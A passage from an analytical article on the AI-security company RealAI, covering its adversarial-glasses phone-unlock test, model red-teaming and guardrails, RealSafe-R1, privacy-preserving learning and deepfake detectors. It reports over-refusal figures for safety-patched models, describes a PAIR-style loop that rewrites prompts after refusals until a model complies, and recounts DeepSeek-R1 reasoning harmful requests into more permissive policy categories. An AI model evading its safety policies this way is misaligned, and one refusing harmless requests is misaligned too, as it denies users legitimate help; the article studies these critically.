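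These results concern models from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger models may need different training. The research has continued. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) cites both papers and a later one on correcting unsafe reasoning, which Zhu and Dong wrote with eight others, again without Zhang Bo. Tsinghua University's staff profile *Yinpeng DONG* says Dong's alignment method has been applied to "the safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1". This probably means RealSafe-R1, which the team made from models DeepSeek had already published. It isn't evidence that DeepSeek adopted the method.

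### The glasses that unlocked 19 phones

In January 2021 RealAI tried an adversarial attack on products already in use. Kang reported that the team tested an iPhone 11 and 19 Android phones from the five leading Chinese brands, ranging from cheap models to a flagship released a month earlier. The team started from a photograph of the phone's owner, computed a pattern for the area around the eyes, and printed it on paper that a tester wore on a glasses frame. All 19 Android phones unlocked within 15 minutes, but the iPhone did not. The team also got past face checks in about a dozen apps, including some government and financial ones, and opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

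The glasses attack differs from the noise in the benchmarks. The phone had to mistake the tester for one particular person, not just fail to recognise the tester. The pattern could also be as bold as the team liked, as long as it stayed on the frame, because the phone doesn't check whether glasses look odd. The method is still to search for the input that pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

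The test is good evidence that the weakness exists outside the laboratory. The pattern worked on many commercial products despite any distortion from the printer, the lighting and the phone's camera. But the test doesn't measure how often criminals do this or how much it costs their victims. An attacker would need the phone, a photograph of its owner and an algorithm that RealAI itself described as difficult to develop. Tim Li, research director at the Beijing testing firm Qingfei, made a similar point in the South China Morning Post's *Companies are hacking facial recognition to make it safer*, saying that attacks on face recognition are possible but may not be worth the time.

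The figure of 19 out of 20 is less informative than it looks, even as a measurement of the phones. Phones from the same maker may share software, so the 19 successes may not be independent. Kang also does not say how many attempts each phone took. IOActive (2025), a security company that tests face unlock, compares products fairly by calculating each phone's "spoof acceptance rate", the share of fake faces it accepts.

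There is also no mention of a control. If an ordinary printed photo would have unlocked the same phones, the pattern was unnecessary and the test shows little about adversarial examples in particular. Later tests make this a serious possibility. *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* (Speight, 2026) reported that the British consumer group Which? had tested 208 phones since October 2022 and fooled 133 of them, or 64%, with a printed photo. The failure rate was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reported a similar result from another consumer association in July, with 92 of 133 phones failing.

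The phones that pass include those with Apple's Face ID, which projects thousands of dots to measure the depth of a face. That may be why the iPhone 11 stayed locked in RealAI's test, since a flat print has the wrong shape. However, Qingfei's detailed models of faces have fooled Face ID. Google's recent Pixel phones pass without depth sensors, using an ordinary flat image and better software.

Face-recognition models are also still vulnerable to adversarial examples in 2026. The Debrief's *New DARPA-Funded AI Tool Can Defeat Modern Facial Recognition Systems* describes DiffProtect, a tool that slightly alters the expression or lighting in a digital photo so that software no longer recognises the person. It worked against commercial services, including China's Face++ and Aliyun. Its makers intend it to protect privacy and did not test it on phone locks.

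### Can a seller of defences be trusted to report attacks?

A frightening demonstration also advertises RealAI, because the remedy the company suggested in 2021, a module that checks for adversarial examples during face recognition, is close to its own line of business. RealAI therefore had a reason to choose a dramatic test and leave out the less dramatic one with a printed photo.

The usual reply is that makers can fix a flaw only once they know about it, and that a criminal who found it first would have kept it secret. This is a good reason to want such tests, whoever pays for them. A commercial motive may affect which results a company publishes, but it doesn't change whether an attack unlocks a phone. The consumer group Which?, which doesn't sell defences against these attacks, has since found that face unlock on many phones is even easier to fool than RealAI's test suggested.

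The reply is weaker if nobody can check whether a fix followed. Kang's report names none of the Android brands and includes no response from a phone maker. Which? named each phone it tested, and makers responded. According to Speight, Honor and Motorola described face unlock on the affected phones as a convenience, and Motorola recommended a PIN, password or pattern for better protection. Fairphone said that Android blocks its face unlock from financial apps and that it was reviewing its warnings. OnePlus pointed to a notice that users must read before turning on the feature. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones failed the photo test, but the S26 phones passed. Speight doesn't say whether bad publicity led to the improvement, but buyers can at least see that it happened, which they can't do for the 19 phones RealAI unlocked.

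## RealAI's products for security, privacy and detection

The module that RealAI recommended after the phone test serves the same general purpose as RealSafe, the company's platform for testing and hardening models. The company also offers RealSecure, for learning from private data, and several detectors of forged media, including RealBelieve (2024), its first product for ordinary computer users. Since 2025 it has added systems for large language models. Most claims about these products come from RealAI, but other researchers have tested one of them, a set of language models called RealSafe-R1, with mixed results.

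### RealSafe and the tools for language models

A customer gives RealSafe a trained model, such as a face-recognition network. The platform attacks the model, reports where it fails and offers ways to harden it. The report's value depends on how strong the attacks are. Dong and Zhu's team showed in their benchmark that a network that fails completely against an attacker who knows its weights can look fairly safe when tested only with weaker attacks.

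RealAI also tests and hardens language models. In August 2026 the *Beijing Youth Daily* (北京青年报) reported that the company had built a "red-team" model, an AI that plays the attacker, to test the leading large models on the market. The newspaper gave no technical details, but a published attack called PAIR shows how such a tool can work. One model writes a prompt, reads the target's refusal, rewrites the prompt and tries again until the target complies or the attempts run out. Zhang and colleagues used PAIR to test RealSafe-R1. This kind of test produces a collection of prompts that made the target misbehave.

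To harden models, RealAI sells "guardrails" meant to keep their answers trustworthy and within the rules. A guardrail can be a separate program that screens a model's inputs and outputs, or extra training that changes the model itself, as with RealSafe-R1. A separate program is easy to update, but it doesn't protect anyone who runs the model without it. Extra training stays with the model when people download it, though *DeepSeek-R1* warns that further training can damage a public model's built-in protections. RealSafe-R1 has the same weakness because anyone can download and retrain it.

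The most informative outside test of RealSafe-R1 is in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares it with the same DeepSeek models trained on only 1,000 safety examples, a fifteenth of the number used for RealSafe-R1. With 7 billion weights, the two versions resisted harmful requests about equally well. With 32 billion, RealSafe-R1 complied with them more often. At both sizes, it also refused harmless requests significantly more often and scored lower on reasoning, so the choice of examples evidently mattered more than their number. The testers were promoting their own method and had a reason to want this result, but the finding about refusals agrees with the RealSafe-R1 team's own figures.

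Other safety patches have similar side effects. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts before patching, but 41.2% with one patch and 36.4% with another. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for RealSafe-R1, whose team measured 8.4% for the same model before training. The study also scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long text, so that the model had to infer the aim. The patches helped, but the models still missed many of these requests. This matters for RealAI's plans to put language models into important business systems, where they may have to read long documents from strangers.

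Researchers still use RealSafe-R1 as a point of comparison, most recently in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a November paper on rewarding models for safe reasoning. This is some evidence that RealSafe-R1 has influenced research, but it isn't evidence of sales.

### RealSecure and learning from private data

RealSecure is RealAI's product for privacy-preserving learning, which lets several organisations produce a joint model or prediction without showing each other their raw records. For example, a bank that wants to predict fraud has records of only its own customers. It could learn more by pooling data with other banks, but may be unable to because of the law or unwilling to because of its own interests.

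In federated averaging, each bank trains a copy of the same model on its own computers and sends only the resulting weights to a server. The server averages them, giving more influence to banks with more customers, and sends the result back for another round. Suppose one bank has 1,000 customers and arrives at a weight of 0.2, while another has 3,000 customers and arrives at 0.6. The joint weight is

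(1,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.6) / 4,000 = 0.5

No customer record has left either bank, but Wang, Huo and colleagues (2023) warn that exchanging parameters can still leak private data. For example, a model might predict a number by multiplying a customer's income and debt by two weights and adding a constant. During training, the correction to each weight is proportional to the prediction error times the matching input, and the correction to the constant is proportional to the error alone. If the income is 4, the debt 2 and the error 0.5, the three corrections are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.5. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the last and recover 4 and 2 exactly. Averaging the corrections over thousands of customers makes this much harder but doesn't rule out leaks about individuals.

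Secret sharing hides the numbers themselves. Suppose the banks want to add 30 and 50 without revealing either, and agree to work modulo 100, which here means keeping only the last two digits. The bank with 30 picks 71 at random and pairs it with 59, because 71 + 59 = 130, which leaves 30. It sends 71 to server A and 59 to server B. The other bank splits 50 into 12 and 38, and sends 12 to server A and 38 to server B. Server A adds 71 and 12 to get 83, and server B adds 59 and 38 to get 97. The two totals add up to 180, which leaves 80, the correct sum.

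Neither server's data reveals an input on its own. Server A holds the number 71, which is compatible with any secret from 0 to 99, depending on the share on server B. Real systems use a modulus far larger than 100, because with a modulus of 100, 60 + 50 would come out as 10.

Addition is the easy part. To multiply two shared numbers, the servers need

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

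Server A holds a₁ and b₁, and server B holds a₂ and b₂. Computing a₁b₂ and a₂b₁ requires numbers from both servers, so they must exchange disguised values for each multiplication. Neural networks also constantly check whether a number is above zero, which is even slower. 白浩 and colleagues (2026), in *基于秘密分享的高效隐私保护卷积神经网络预测*, replaced that check with a quadratic formula and made predictions 2 to 15 times faster than existing methods without losing accuracy. The altered networks needed 5 to 42 minutes of retraining. The team worked on image networks and left transformers, the design behind most language models, for later.

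Secret sharing fails if the two servers combine their shares, so different organisations have to run them. The result can also reveal the inputs. If two banks add their figures, a bank that contributed 30 and sees a total of 80 knows that the other contributed 50. Federated averaging between two banks has the same problem. A bank that knows how many customers each has, its own weight of 0.2 and the joint weight of 0.5 can work out the other's weight of 0.6. With twenty banks, subtraction would reveal only the combined contribution of the other nineteen.

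Systems for finance therefore often combine several techniques. *Fed-RD* (Khan, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) combines federated learning with two other techniques to detect financial crime. One is secure computation on hidden inputs, which includes secret sharing. The other is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that any one person's data can barely affect the result. The method covers banks with different customers, as in the example above, and organisations that hold different facts about the same customers. Simple averaging doesn't suit the second situation because no organisation has all the inputs the model needs.

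Privacy also makes it harder to prevent poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad training data. 魏立斐, 陈聪聪 and colleagues (2020), in *机器学习的安全问题及隐私保护*, list poisoning among the main threats to machine learning. If no bank can inspect another's records, a dishonest participant can poison the joint model more easily. A customer that uses RealSecure may therefore have a greater need for something like RealSafe.

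RealSecure reportedly converts ordinary machine-learning code into a protected form, which would save programmers from redesigning every calculation. This is technically feasible because a training program breaks down into additions, multiplications and comparisons, and software can substitute a protected version of each. *SecretFlow-SPU* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from the Chinese finance company Ant Group that does this. No comparable technical paper or other firm source confirms the claim about RealSecure. The World Internet Conference's description supports the more general claim that RealAI offers tools for computing on private data. There is no good evidence that RealAI uses federated averaging or secret sharing, although a product of this kind would probably need at least one of them.

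### RealBelieve and the detectors behind it

RealBelieve checks text, pictures, video and sound, and warns the user if it judges them to be AI-made. People can upload a file or let a browser plugin monitor pages and video calls, much as antivirus software does. Sun described it as the first product in the world to detect AI-made content in real time. According to Sixth Tone's *China Has a Problem With AI Fraud*, the company claimed only that it would be the first such tool released in China. The latter claim is more believable, because Intel had announced a real-time deepfake detector, FakeCatcher, in November 2022. "World's first" could hold only for a narrower category, such as consumer plugins.

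RealAI already had detectors for businesses, including the one it launched in Shanghai in 2021. Its co-founder Xiao Zihao told Sixth Tone that the company decided to make a consumer tool, RealBelieve, because of Sora, the video generator OpenAI announced in February 2024. RealAI spent three months on the tool, mostly shrinking its existing detectors until they could run on a normal computer. RealBelieve was in beta testing in June 2024, with no date for a full release.

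Xiao described to Xinmin Weekly (2023) two kinds of clue that a video is fake. Software that replaces a face leaves traces of editing that a camera would not produce. A forged person may also behave oddly, for example by not blinking for a long time. The company trains detectors on collections of forgeries and also looks for inconsistencies between consecutive frames. The platform then estimates how likely the video is to be fake and responds accordingly.

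Xiao said these methods were 99.9% accurate on public datasets and among the best in the industry in practice, but gave no figure for practical use. Even 99.9% accuracy in practice might not be enough. Suppose one video call in 10,000 is fake, and the detector is right 99.9% of the time about both fake and genuine calls. In a million calls, it would catch nearly all of the 100 fakes but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about ten out of eleven warnings would be wrong. A bank can respond to a warning by asking the customer for a second proof of identity, but someone who keeps getting false warnings during calls with relatives will probably switch the tool off.

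RealAI also claimed that RealBelieve could flag content "over 90% AI-generated" within milliseconds. The figure describes the content that the tool can catch, not how often it makes mistakes. Such a threshold could also exclude some of the most dangerous material. Xiao told Sixth Tone that the biggest difficulty was criminals who mix human and AI-made content.

Xiao Yanghua, a computer scientist at Fudan University, gave the closest thing to an independent assessment. He told Sixth Tone that older detection tools could take up to a minute, while newer ones took only seconds or milliseconds. He considered this progress but thought that detection could only mitigate fraud and that solving the problem required regulation. The progress he described was in speed, and neither Sixth Tone nor Sun reported an outside test of accuracy.

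RealAI put losses from AI fraud at 16.7 million yuan in 2023 and 185.7 million in roughly the first half of 2024. But one fraud in Hong Kong, in which an employee joined a video call with a faked version of their boss, cost more than 25 million US dollars, or about 180 million yuan. If RealAI counted that case, it makes up nearly all of the 2024 figure, and the other losses were lower than in 2023. Losses of this size are a good reason for companies to check large payments, but they don't show that ordinary people faced ten times as much AI fraud.

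### Clients and the 2026 funding

According to Sun, Tian Tian said in June 2024 that RealAI had served over 100 clients in government, finance and other sectors. Sixth Tone, also relying on the company, listed major Chinese banks, mobile networks and technology firms among its clients. Neither report named a client. Xiao told Xinmin Weekly that RealAI's products are used to block deepfakes during identity checks at some financial institutions and to spot livestreams in which AI copies of celebrities sell goods.

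These accounts make it likely that RealAI has real customers, particularly in finance. They don't indicate how much the customers use the products, since a client could be a bank that screens every new account or an office that once paid for a test. I'd normally expect 

a security company with this many clients to have a few it could name, although banks and government offices often prefer not to reveal who protects their systems. Evidence that RealAI has helped write technical standards is missing too.

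*AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (可, 2026) reported in July 2026 that RealAI had completed two funding rounds, B1 and B2, worth several hundred million yuan in total. The investors included Xinglian Capital (星连资本), a digital-trade fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group, Zhuoyuan Asia (卓源亚洲), Zhuoyuan Capital (卓源资本), Fudi Venture Capital (福迪创投) and the Tsinghua alumni seed fund. A report by 投中网 has the same wording, so both probably drew on a company announcement. Neither gives RealAI's revenue or the size of each round.

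RealAI intends to spend the money mainly on developing and selling "safe and trustworthy large-model systems" (安全可信大模型系统), so that companies can use large models at scale in their key operations. Tian made the same commercial argument in 2024. The investors evidently expect a market for such systems, but their investment doesn't show whether the systems work. Tian also told 北京青年报 that the company would continue its safety research as embodied AI develops and release new products when the time was right.

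### Do the products carry out Zhang's programme?

In a 2020 article, Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang proposed making AI robust and explainable by combining knowledge with data. Most of RealAI's products instead test or patch existing deep-learning systems. RealSafe looks for weaknesses in a finished model. RealSecure changes who can see the data, but the resulting model can be as opaque and as easy to fool as any other.

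The deepfake detectors come closest to the article's method. That people blink is knowledge about people, and Xiao described clues such as missing blinks as violations of common sense. A system built along the lines of the 2020 article might find the eyes with a neural network, count the blinks and apply a rule that a minute without one is suspicious. It could then give "no blink in 60 seconds" as its reason, which a bank clerk could check. Xiao's description doesn't make clear whether RealAI's detectors apply rules of this kind or simply learn the pattern from examples. A forger can also add blinks, so the system would need many other rules as well.

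Zhang and colleagues considered using explicit rules for RealSafe-R1, a patched version of DeepSeek-R1. When they gave DeepSeek-R1 written safety policies, the model sometimes avoided the stricter ones by reasoning that a harmful request belonged in a more permissive category. They therefore settled for a plain instruction to refuse. The patched models have no separate store of knowledge and no program to enforce the rules.

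This failure is arguably a point in favour of Zhang Bo's approach. R1 could reason its way around the policies because the same network read them and decided whether they applied. If a bank's language model drafts a transfer and an ordinary program then checks the amount against the customer's limit, the model's reasoning can't affect that check, because the program only compares two numbers. A guardrail like this would combine a learned system with explicit knowledge, though only for rules that somebody can state precisely. RealAI may sell such guardrails, but the newspaper's description is too short to tell.

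Patching is arguably a step towards third-generation AI. Researchers need to know how models fail before they can design better ones, and a company that attacks many commercial systems will see failures that a university laboratory won't. The 2020 article included defences that used no symbolic knowledge, so such work was within its programme. Customers can also use a patch now, while the article's triple-space model was a proposal without a working system. Developers could later add explicit rules to a guardrail that starts as a learned filter.

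Selling patches, however, rewards different work from Zhang's programme, which aims to make models less fragile in the first place. RealAI can earn money from patches for as long as models remain fragile. A bank pays to protect the model it has, and may need a new test and a new patch when it replaces that model. Lessons from one model also may not carry over to the next. RealSafe-R1, for example, protects a family of models from January 2025, and its training examples are in R1's own style.

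The second case is stronger on present evidence. RealAI shares the programme's aims, and its attacks on real products are useful whatever theory lies behind them, but none of its own products clearly uses the method that made Zhang's proposal distinctive. The large-model systems funded by the new money could change this. A product that contains explicit knowledge and withstands attacks better than the same product without that knowledge would be evidence of such a change.
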